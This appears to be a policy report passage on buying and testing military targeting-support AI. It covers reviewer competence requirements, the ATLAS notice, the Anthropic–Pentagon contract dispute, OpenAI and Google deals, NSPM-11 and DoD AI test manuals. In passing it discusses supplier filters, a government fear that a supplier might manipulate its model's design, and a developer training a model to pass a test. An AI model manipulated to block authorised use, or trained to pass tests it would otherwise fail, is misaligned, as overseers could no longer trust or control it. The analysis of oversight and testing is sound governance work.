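| Competence | Before handling real nominations, each reviewer shall catch at least 18 of 20 wrong nominations in a set of 100, and reject no more than 8 of the 80 sound ones. Reviewers shall repeat this after any update that changes the software's typical errors. | Scores for each reviewer and software version. |
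| Authority to refuse | Rejecting or deferring shall take no more clicks than approving. A rejected nomination shall return only with new evidence, and the unit shall not rate reviewers by how many they approve. | Testers count the clicks and resubmit rejected nominations. Inspectors read the unit's staff appraisal rules. |
| Record | For each decision the software shall store the reviewer, the software version, what the screen showed, the start and end times, the result and the reason. No user shall be able to alter the entry. | An outsider reconstructs 50 decisions from the log alone. |

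Some of these requirements bind the supplier and others bind the military. A company can build a one-click reject button, but it can't stop a colonel from questioning the night shift's high rejection rate. The rule on staff ratings therefore belongs in the concept of employment, where the armed force instructs its own personnel.

The wording also has to rule out easy ways to pass without meeting the requirement's purpose. Without the limit on rejecting sound nominations, a reviewer could pass the competence check by rejecting everything. The information requirement defines a conflict as a different label on the same object because "all relevant evidence" would let the supplier decide what was relevant. This definition would still miss other conflicts, such as a phone intercept suggesting that a family had moved into the building. No definition covers every conflict, and a long list of sources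 can make the important one hard to find.

### How the United States sets requirements

From 2003 the Pentagon set many of its requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, or JCIDS. A military service first described a gap in what its forces could do. If it decided new equipment should fill the gap, it wrote a more detailed document with key performance parameters, the few measures that mattered most. Each had a threshold and a more ambitious objective. For the more important programmes, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council had to validate the document. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chairs the council, and the services' vice chiefs sit on it. A programme office turned the approved document into specifications for a contract.

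Human-systems integration, the engineering discipline that fits a system to its users' tasks, workload, training and limits, entered the requirements process through the detailed document. That document had to address human factors, staffing and training as well as hardware. A service could have made reviewers' error rate a key performance parameter for targeting software, giving it the same standing as speed or range. No public document shows that any service did so.

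The system was unpopular. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2025), by a co-author of the critical report *Required to Fail*, called it "a cathedral of paperwork disconnected from dollars or impact". The main complaint was that the council validated needs without providing money to meet them. In a memo of 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the system closed within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The copy on the Pentagon's website, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November. It seems to be a reissue, because it contains, word for word, a passage that Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo*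 (2025) quoted in August.

Under the memo, each service decides its own requirements. As far as the law allows, the council stops validating them and instead ranks the joint force's "Key Operational Problems" once a year. A new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman, chooses among those problems and recommends money for them from a reserve fund. Another new body works with industry on experiments. A service's document becomes a joint requirement only if the vice chairman signs a memo giving a legal basis and a reason. The Joint Staff then has 15 days and one round of comments to settle it.

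The replacement, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026, according to the MHSRS briefing *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*. The briefing uses the term "Joint Operational Problems" and describes the change as a shift from "document-heavy compliance" to speed and integration.

The reform removes one of the points at which someone outside the programme might have asked about the operator's review time. That opportunity may not have been very useful, because the council dealt with every kind of equipment and, since 2020, the Pentagon has had a separate route for software that mostly bypassed JCIDS. On that route, a short statement of needs replaces the detailed document, and the users' side signs an agreement to take part in development alongside the engineers. The agreement doesn't require either side to set a threshold for checking.

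The programme office is now mainly responsible for bringing in human-systems integration. Under a 2022 Pentagon instruction, programme managers must plan for it from early in a programme, including staffing, training and screen design. This helps if a manager has a requirement to work from. Without one, a specialist may be able to show that reviewers are overloaded but not that the supplier is at fault.

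The Office of the Secretary of War memo and its five attachments never mention operators, training or human factors. They tell the services to remove "low-value-add review, approval, staffing, documentation, or certification processes" and to let acquisition staff trade performance for speed or cost. These instructions are reasonable for buying trucks, but a manager buying targeting software could treat a workload study as low-value documentation, or give up three minutes of checking for an earlier delivery. The services could equally use their new freedom to write better requirements than the joint council did, since they know their own headquarters. The outcome depends on the reviews of their own processes that the memo ordered.

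### The ATLAS notice of 2019

A rare public example shows how a policy sentence can be added to a military purchase without changing the purchase itself. In February 2019 the US Army invited companies to submit ideas for ATLAS, then short for Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. Defense Daily's *Army Holding Industry Day In March For New Autonomous Weapon Targeting Program* quoted the Army's request for "autonomous target acquisition technology" for use on ground combat vehicles. Inside Defense quoted the plan to build "fire-control capabilities into a weapon system". According to the notice, the vehicle should "acquire, identify, and engage targets at least 3X faster than the current manual process".

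That figure is close to a proper threshold, with a measure, a minimum and a baseline. The crew appear only as the slow "manual process" that the machine has to beat, and there is no matching figure for mistakes.

After a headline about "killing machines", the Army revised the notice. In Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019), an Army official said the Office of the Secretary of Defense had "suggested" the changes. The Army added one paragraph, which Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed in full. It states that autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems "remain subject to the guidelines" in Directive 3000.09, that the notice changes no policy, and that all uses of AI in the programme "will be evaluated" against the department's legal and ethical standards. According to Gizmodo's *U.S.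 Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder*, the Army left the original wording unchanged, so the demand for triple speed stayed.

The paragraph changed almost nothing of substance. ATLAS would aim a vehicle's gun, so the directive applied to it with or without the paragraph. The promise of evaluation could have added something, but it didn't specify an evaluator, a date or a pass mark. A company that had already drafted its proposal had no new feature to design. At most, the paragraph warned bidders against offering a gun that fired by itself.

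The added paragraph reassured people, partly because they read more into it than it contained. BBC's *US seeks to allay fears over killer robots* reported that the update emphasised "the key role of humans in the aiming process" and that the directive required "a human finger on every trigger". The added paragraph doesn't mention humans or aiming, and the directive doesn't require a human to pull every trigger.

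The engineers' answers were much better than those in the notice. Bob Stephan, the project officer, told Breaking Defense (*ATLAS*, 2019) that a soldier would have to press a palm switch before the gun could fire. The software would list "objects of interest", and the crew could add or delete items. Crews could also turn ATLAS off. Once the gun had swung round, the gunner would look through the sights, identify the target and decide whether to fire.

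The palm switch is easy to turn into a requirement that no command from the software shall fire the gun while the switch is released. Testers could try to make the software fire it anyway. The look through the sights is harder to turn into a requirement because, according to the same article, a frightened gunner can skip it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that bright red cross-hairs around an object may encourage soldiers to shoot, while yellow may encourage caution. A requirement could specify neutral markings until the gunner has confirmed what the object is, and a time limit that includes time to look through the sights. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wanted more, arguing that people fully engaged in the decision "should be actively identifying targets" instead of waiting for the machine.

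Engineers' assurances about a system also hold only until its design changes. Breaking Defense reported that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger, but the Army's acquisition chief, Bruce Jette, said in the same article that the Army might later explore a less hands-on form of control.

By October 2020, the "Automated" in the system's name had become "Aided". In *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, the caption to an Army video, Thompson (2020) says crews would be able to engage three targets in the time one normally takes. So the speed goal remained after the public row, the extra paragraph and the change of name.

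The project's slogan was "time is a weapon". A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tried the prototype that autumn. When the reporter tapped a picture of a target on a touchscreen, the turret swung towards it and the system chose the ammunition. Forty-four soldiers had tried the prototype since August, without live rounds, and the Army was collecting their views on the interface. This wasn't a formal developmental test, but it was a sensible way to find out what users need while the design is still easy to change.

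The Army also hoped that such AI would let one person do the work of both commander and gunner. In today's tanks, the commander picks a target and the gunner finds it in the sights, so two people look at it. The faster system would have one human check instead of two, even if every click worked as the engineers promised. It could still meet a requirement that mentions only "the operator".

### What newer notices ask for

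Speed is still prominent in the Army's published aims. The contracting site OrangeSlices AI reposted a notice, whose number places it in fiscal year 2024, about the software the Army uses to plan artillery fire and coordinate targets. The Army wanted new products to "improve decision making and accelerate kill chains against a near-peer threat". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

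"Improve decision making" concerns the people who use the software, but it is too vague to test. Decisions may improve by being faster, better supported by evidence or less often wrong, and these goals can conflict. "Accelerate" is much easier to turn into a number, which gives it an advantage when engineers set priorities.

Another U.S. Army notice describes JTIC2S, a software suite planned to replace the Army's target-coordination system. The suite is to support "target development and management" for American and coalition forces, so it would count as targeting-support AI if the Army added software that detects or ranks targets. For the related artillery software, the Army expected to make companies start from a government-built product, again citing time, in order to "enable a compressed software (SW) deployment timeline".

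On 8 January 2025 the Air Force issued the Air Force Research Laboratory's *2025 MAINSAIL and ATOMATA Industry Day Notice* (2025), about two projects on identifying objects at sea and in the air. One aim, as summarised in HigherGov's *2025 MAINSAIL and ATOMATA Industry Day*, is to improve "air-to-air combat identification performance", meaning how well a force tells hostile aircraft from others. A later requirement would have to specify whether this means the performance of the software alone or of the pilot and software together. If the software alone identifies 95% of aircraft correctly, the two together may do better or worse, depending on whether the pilot catches the other 5%.

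Notices like these come early, and later documents may add duties for the operator, so they are weak evidence of what the finished requirement will contain. But companies start designing from them. The Army could easily improve them by pairing every speed goal with a limit on errors. For example, it could ask for decisions in half the time with no more wrong approvals than its current staff make. It would first have to measure how many they make, which would be valuable in itself.

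Buyers can also ask suppliers to document the operator's role. Bruce Nagy, an engineer at a US Navy weapons centre, proposed an "AI Development Plan" that suppliers would deliver under the contract. According to Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, the supplier should justify its chosen level of autonomy and explain why a lower one wouldn't do. It should also document how the design "can or cannot include human in the loop oversight" and, if that oversight is limited, describe the weaknesses and expected success rate of each AI technique.

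Nagy developed the plan from a trial project with two package-delivery robots, a very different setting from a targeting cell. Still, the list of weaknesses is what a trainer would need to choose incorrect nominations to include in a competence check. The words "can or cannot" limit the plan, because a supplier can comply by honestly reporting that its design leaves no room for oversight. The buyer still needs a requirement that rules out such a design.

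### Before the tender, or as the software develops

Goussac and Boulanin want responsible use settled before the tender because it may be hard to "retrofit" later. By then the supplier has made choices about the interface, the explanations and the means of oversight. For example, logging what the screen showed is a modest job if engineers plan for it from the start. Adding that log to a finished product that assembles each screen from dozens of changing data feeds, and keeps none of them, could mean rebuilding much of the system.

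They also recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. A start-up could then design for these before meeting a procurement official. Some figures would have to stay secret, since an enemy who knew the exact error rate for camouflaged vehicles could exploit it. But publishing a rule that rejection must take no more clicks than approval would not help an enemy.

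Anke Allenhöfer makes the argument from a lawyer's perspective in *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. She is lead counsel at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces. She notes that the law of war sets standards without prescribing technical solutions, so engineers choose the solutions, and governments can influence those choices through what they buy.

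Allenhöfer would divide the criteria in two. Compliance with the law of war, broken down into verifiable points, would be mandatory, and a product that failed would drop out of the tender. Explainability, traceability, robustness and auditability would earn extra points, which would reward companies for investing in them. But bidders can make up lost points elsewhere, so if auditability is worth 10 points in 100, a company with a poor log can still win on price and speed. For targeting-support AI, a basic log and a working reject option seem better treated as mandatory, with extra points for doing them especially well.

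The main objection, which Goussac and Boulanin take seriously, is that requirements fixed in advance become outdated. Traditional procurement assumes that the need stays the same, while AI developers train, test and retrain. Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. The problem predates AI. In the 1980s the software engineer Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" method, in which developers repeat a cycle of planning, building and evaluating, because the step-by-step approach suited complex software badly. Britain's current procurement model makes spiral development the default.

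The objection is strongest against detailed specifications. A document that names the data sources on the screen may be out of date by the second release. A minimum review time can also become outdated, because a clearer display might let reviewers do in six minutes what used to take ten. If nobody is allowed to change the minimum, staff will learn to work around it.

The objection is much weaker against requirements that describe the result. Reviewers need to catch wrong nominations whatever model produced them, and an investigator needs to know what was on the screen whether the software was version 3 or version 30. A programme can keep those requirements fixed while the software changes every fortnight, and let a named official revise the review time when a trial supports it. The official could shorten the review time or lengthen it, perhaps to fifteen minutes if the software becomes faster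 but makes subtler mistakes.

In the invented headquarters, a full day's trial takes 100 reviewer-hours. If the supplier released an update every two weeks, repeating the trial each time would take 2,600 hours a year, more than one person's full-time work. A sensible programme would run the full trial only for updates that change what the software detects, how it ranks targets or what reviewers see, and run a shorter check on the others. The supplier will usually know first which kind of update it has written, so the requirement has to oblige it to tell the buyer which kind it is before release.

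Goussac and Boulanin think that close contact with suppliers can help a military question whether it needs a capability at all, but warn that it can also let industry shape the requirements. The engineers who worked alongside Maven's users were well placed to discover what reviewers find difficult. But it is up to the buyer to write down a minimum standard for the reviewers' checks, and the supplier has little reason to propose one that its own product might fail.

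## What the contract fixes: permitted uses, access and changes

A headquarters may want ten minutes of checking per nomination and a log of every decision, but it can hold a supplier only to what the contract requires. The contract also covers what a requirements document often leaves out, such as what the military may use the software for and what each side can do if the other breaks the agreement.

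### What a contract can settle about oversight

Terms on permitted uses set out what the buyer may do with the product. A supplier might license a language model for summarising intelligence reports but not for proposing targets.

The contract's access terms determine what the buyer can see. Suppose reviewers notice that the software keeps nominating water tankers as rocket launchers. The programme office could use the supplier's test data to find out whether the supplier already knew, and the logs to count how many tankers other reviewers had approved. If the contract gave it access to neither, it would have to rely on the supplier's answer.

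The contract sets out who may change the model, how much notice the buyer gets, and whether the old version stays available while testers examine the new one. It also sets out what happens if one side doesn't comply, usually a deadline to fix the problem, a claim for money or the end of the contract.

People use "human oversight" to mean both a supplier's limit on use and a duty on the military's own operator. If a supplier forbids the use of its AI in fully autonomous weapons, the military complies as long as a person approves each strike. A duty on the operator would require that person to open the evidence, take enough time and record a reason, so an officer who approved a nomination in two seconds would breach it even though the approval met the supplier's limit.

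A contract is a poor place to impose a duty on military reviewers. If the Pentagon promised Palantir that reviewers would spend ten minutes on each nomination, only Palantir could complain if they spent three, and the Pentagon is its customer. The military has to order its own personnel to spend that time. The contract can oblige the supplier to provide what the order depends on, including the log, a working reject button, notice of changes, and a test copy of the software in which trainers can plant wrong nominations.

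### Purchasing routes and bargaining power

How much each side can demand depends partly on how the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology). Several fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) adds the complications that arise when an integrator (a company that builds other firms' products into its own system) stands between the developer and the government.

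| Route | Starting terms | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The supplier's standard terms, including its limits on use | Favours the supplier. The government can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and may want more money. |
| AI added to an existing software licence | The terms of the existing licence | Favours the supplier, because new AI terms mean renegotiating the whole agreement. |
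| Order from the General Services Administration's schedule of pre-negotiated deals | Whatever that agency negotiated | The office placing the order can change very little. |
| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | Terms written for this purchase | Gives the government the most room to ask for audit rights and test data. It is slow, so agencies often avoid it. |
| Other transaction agreement, for research, prototypes and some production | Whatever the parties agree, outside the FAR | Depends on which side needs the deal more. |
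| Purchase through an integrator | Divided between the government's contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the developer | The developer may have little say over use, and the government little direct access to the developer. |

In 2026 the public argued mostly about whether companies may restrict the government. Tillipman thinks ordinary procurement law lets them do so if the contract allows it, and worries more about what the government fails to obtain. The quick commercial purchasing routes make it hard to secure transparency, audit rights and protection against dependence on one supplier. A military that buys a target-ranking model on standard terms could end up with no right to see the model's error rates.

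The US military gained access to Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in two ways. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic an other transaction agreement worth up to $200 million. Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, and was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tillipman. Anthropic's terms could restrict what Maven used Claude for, but Palantir, as the integrator, stood between Anthropic and the officer who checked the output.

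The route also affects what a supplier can do about a breach. Under a FAR contract, a supplier who objects to the government's conduct usually has to keep performing and make a claim later, generally for money. Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, which governs those claims, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman adds that a right to terminate is no substitute for control over use, because the supplier exercises it after the disputed use has taken place.

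### The January memorandum and Anthropic's refusal

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a supplier's AI for any purpose the law permits. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this phrase as covering refusals and filters built into the software as well as contract terms. Hegseth justified the approach by arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI's behaviour matches what people intend.

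The clause neither creates nor removes a duty on operators. It refers to the law, and the law of war sets no minimum time for checking a target.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating by then. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its military terms already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

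Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things existing law was not written to address. In an email of 15 January, he based the proposals on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and denied second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

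Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

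Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

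The formal determination is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That same day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

The court found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and the company had very little practical power to enforce them. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic could not read them. The company would therefore have had to learn from someone else if an officer had broken the rule on autonomous warfare.

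The terms on changes also favoured the Pentagon. A deployed model stays unchanged until a new one replaces it, and the cloud providers and the department ran their own tests before each replacement. A programme office could have used that moment to check whether Maven's reviewers still caught wrong nominations. The order instead describes tests that compare the model's responses to realistic prompts with baselines and human answers.

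### OpenAI's agreement and its revision

Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The published wording allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use is consistent with the law, operational needs and established safety and oversight rules. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two concerns. Anthropic had asked for prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses, but OpenAI's published terms mostly refer to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons.

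That reference makes little difference to the operator of stand-alone targeting software, because the directive probably doesn't cover such software. Where the directive does apply, the department already had to follow it, but the contract can add a remedy because OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach of contract.

OpenAI also says the contract ties the department to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published excerpt gives this some support because it cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the date doesn't settle whether a later version would replace the one cited, and Trump has since ordered a rewrite of the directive. The contract wording that would answer this is unpublished.

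After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted amendments on 2 March. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services. Tillipman questions the word "intentionally", because an analyst might gather information about Americans as a by-product of another task. The amendments concern surveillance and do not change the position of the person who approves targets.

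OpenAI relies more on its technology than on the contract's wording. According to the account Washington Technology summarises, the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI's security-cleared staff take part in the deployment, and the company keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack". The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that monitor use for signs of forbidden activity. The published terms do not settle whether a filter or the any-lawful-use clause would prevail if the filter blocked a lawful request. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions."

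Anthropic lost its place over prohibitions it had no technical means to enforce. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's wording but says it kept the technical means to block uses. Tillipman notes the irony but adds that the result depends on whether the government is allowed to override OpenAI's filters.

Google followed in late April with a deal for classified work. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, based on a report that Reuters could not verify, the deal states that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

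This clause comes closest to covering the operator's work, since it mentions target selection. But that phrase appears in brackets after "autonomous weapons", so the clause may not cover a tool whose nominations a person approves. "Should not" is also weaker than "shall not", and "appropriate" is as vague here as in Pentagon policy. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", as quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security.

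### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A federal trial judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 27 August the judge ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the first statute. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models. The judge also accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

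The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

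On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. Two weeks earlier, officials had planned to finish moving classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

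On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

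The change of supplier affects operators whoever wins, because language models make different mistakes and a reviewer who had learned when to distrust Claude would have to start again with its replacement. No public document appears to show whether Maven's reviewers practised on the new models' errors before the switch.

### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters appeal to democratic accountability, arguing that voters can remove a president who misuses AI in war but not a software company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) backed the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company is free to criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

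According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to phone the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon also worried that commanders could not rely on such a call during a missile attack. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court that Anthropic might add to its two limits, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

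Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who sided with the Pentagon, suggested at the hearing that an unpredictable model and a supplier the department didn't trust might be enough to justify the supply-risk label, even without sabotage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judge in San Francisco answered a similar argument by noting that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

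Anthropic argues that a lawful use can still be more than the software can safely do. Similarly, a crane's manufacturer states its maximum load, and the legality of lifting doesn't change how much the crane can safely carry. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to run the department's operations. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the San Francisco court that the punishment would discourage people who understand the technology from warning about its misuse.

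The government's objection to a telephone call in the middle of a mission is persuasive. Its objection to a limit that both sides agree in advance is less persuasive, because a department that dislikes the limit can refuse to sign and buy elsewhere. Anthropic's reliability argument justifies a limit until tests show that the software is good enough, but a contract would need to specify which tests and who judges them. Otherwise the customer has to take the company's word on whether the software is dangerous and when it stops being so.

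A third group wants Congress to decide. Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can rewrite it without a public vote, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did within days. The military can also go to a supplier with fewer objections. Altman expected at least one competitor to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A statute would apply to every supplier and to models the military builds itself, where no outside supplier can impose limits.

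Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Legislation has advantages over a contract in who writes the rule and how long it lasts, but Congress is slow and a statute can be as vague as a contract. Congress would still have to address the human check itself in the statute.

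### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, goes beyond suppliers' contractual limits to address what suppliers are technically able to do. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able to block the use of an AI system on which personnel depend for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

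The sentence is ambiguous. If the words about knowledge and approval apply only to modifying a system, a supplier is barred from having an off switch, even with permission. If they apply to the whole list, the government could approve one.

On either reading, a supplier fails the test if it is able to prevent use of the system, even if it never does so. Claude seems to pass as the Pentagon deployed it, because Anthropic couldn't access it. OpenAI's arrangement looks harder to defend, because OpenAI runs the model in its own cloud and controls the filters, so it can presumably block a use, though unpublished terms may let the government override it. A right to end a contract might also count as a way to "prevent use", in which case almost every supplier would fail.

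The rule on modifications could help operators. An update that makes the software flag more trucks would need the government's approval, and the approving official could first require a trial with reviewers. But NSPM-11 doesn't define "materially". A contract could define it to cover any update important enough to need a new trial with reviewers. The contract would also need a fast way to approve urgent repairs, or software with a dangerous fault could remain in use while the supplier waited for approval.

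As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which holds the supplier at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The termination rule also covers subcontractors, such as a developer whose model is part of an integrator's product. An agency can grant a waiver of up to a year where national security requires it, but must report the waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

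CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memo's text is less direct, and it doesn't establish how many incidents make a pattern or whether asking for a limit during negotiations counts as an incident. A cautious supplier will probably assume that it might, and ask for fewer limits. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicted that the policies would become contract requirements.

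The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for civil liberties. The privacy group EPIC dismissed such assurances as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). They are hard to use because the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce them in court. A separate order to bring in models from several suppliers strengthens the government's bargaining position, since a department with several suppliers doesn't depend on any one of them. It also means that reviewers have to learn the typical errors of more than one model.

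### What the two sides bargained over

The dispute shows how quickly limits on military AI can change when they depend on bargaining. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for about two years, then treated the company's refusal to drop them as grounds for exclusion. OpenAI's surveillance terms changed because employees and customers protested. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Few people are likely to boycott a company over review times, such as whether reviewers in a headquarters have three minutes per target or ten.

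The parties negotiated over whether AI may be used without a person, but a person operates targeting-support AI. Claude was reportedly proposing targets through Maven while Anthropic's terms still banned lethal autonomous warfare, which was consistent with the ban as long as someone approved each strike. None of the public terms sets a minimum review time, requires a reviewer to look at the evidence, or gives an investigator a log of what was on the screen.

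The Pentagon could negotiate much of this without giving any company a say over its missions. Access to the logs, notice of changes and a test copy of the software would give the government more control over its supplier. They would also let the government find out how its officers use the software, which no outsider can learn from the contracts.

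## How tests measure the operator's part

If the Pentagon obtains a test copy of its targeting software and access to the logs, testers still have to use them to find out whether reviewers catch wrong nominations. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its specification while engineers are still building it. An operational test checks whether real users can carry out their mission with the system in realistic conditions. American testers have official instructions for both, which are much more exact about the software than about the person checking it.

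The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets the rules for operational tests of AI. It covers stand-alone targeting software, which Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't. The manual defines an AI-enabled system as any software, application or tool "that operates, in whole or in part, using AI", and its definition of AI includes making recommendations. A targeting tool that the Pentagon buys as a program of record, as it now plans to do with Maven, therefore falls under the manual whether or not anyone considers it a weapon.

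The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as those that recognise vehicles in drone video. It excludes generative AI, which writes text or makes images, as well as reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI", but states that it will be updated when test procedures for these mature. In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual's original date and no changes.

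For Maven, the manual therefore covers the vision models that draw yellow boxes but not a language model such as Claude. The Pentagon's general rules for testing software presumably still apply to such a model. But testers have little specialised guidance, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy".

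### The model alone, then the team

Operational testing under the Department of Defense manual starts with data. Developers use a training set to build the model and a validation set to tune it. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both measure the finished model the same way. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. It shares no items with the other sets and must represent real operations, including faulty inputs and situations new to the model. Without it, a developer could train the model to pass the test, and nobody would notice until the model was used somewhere unfamiliar.

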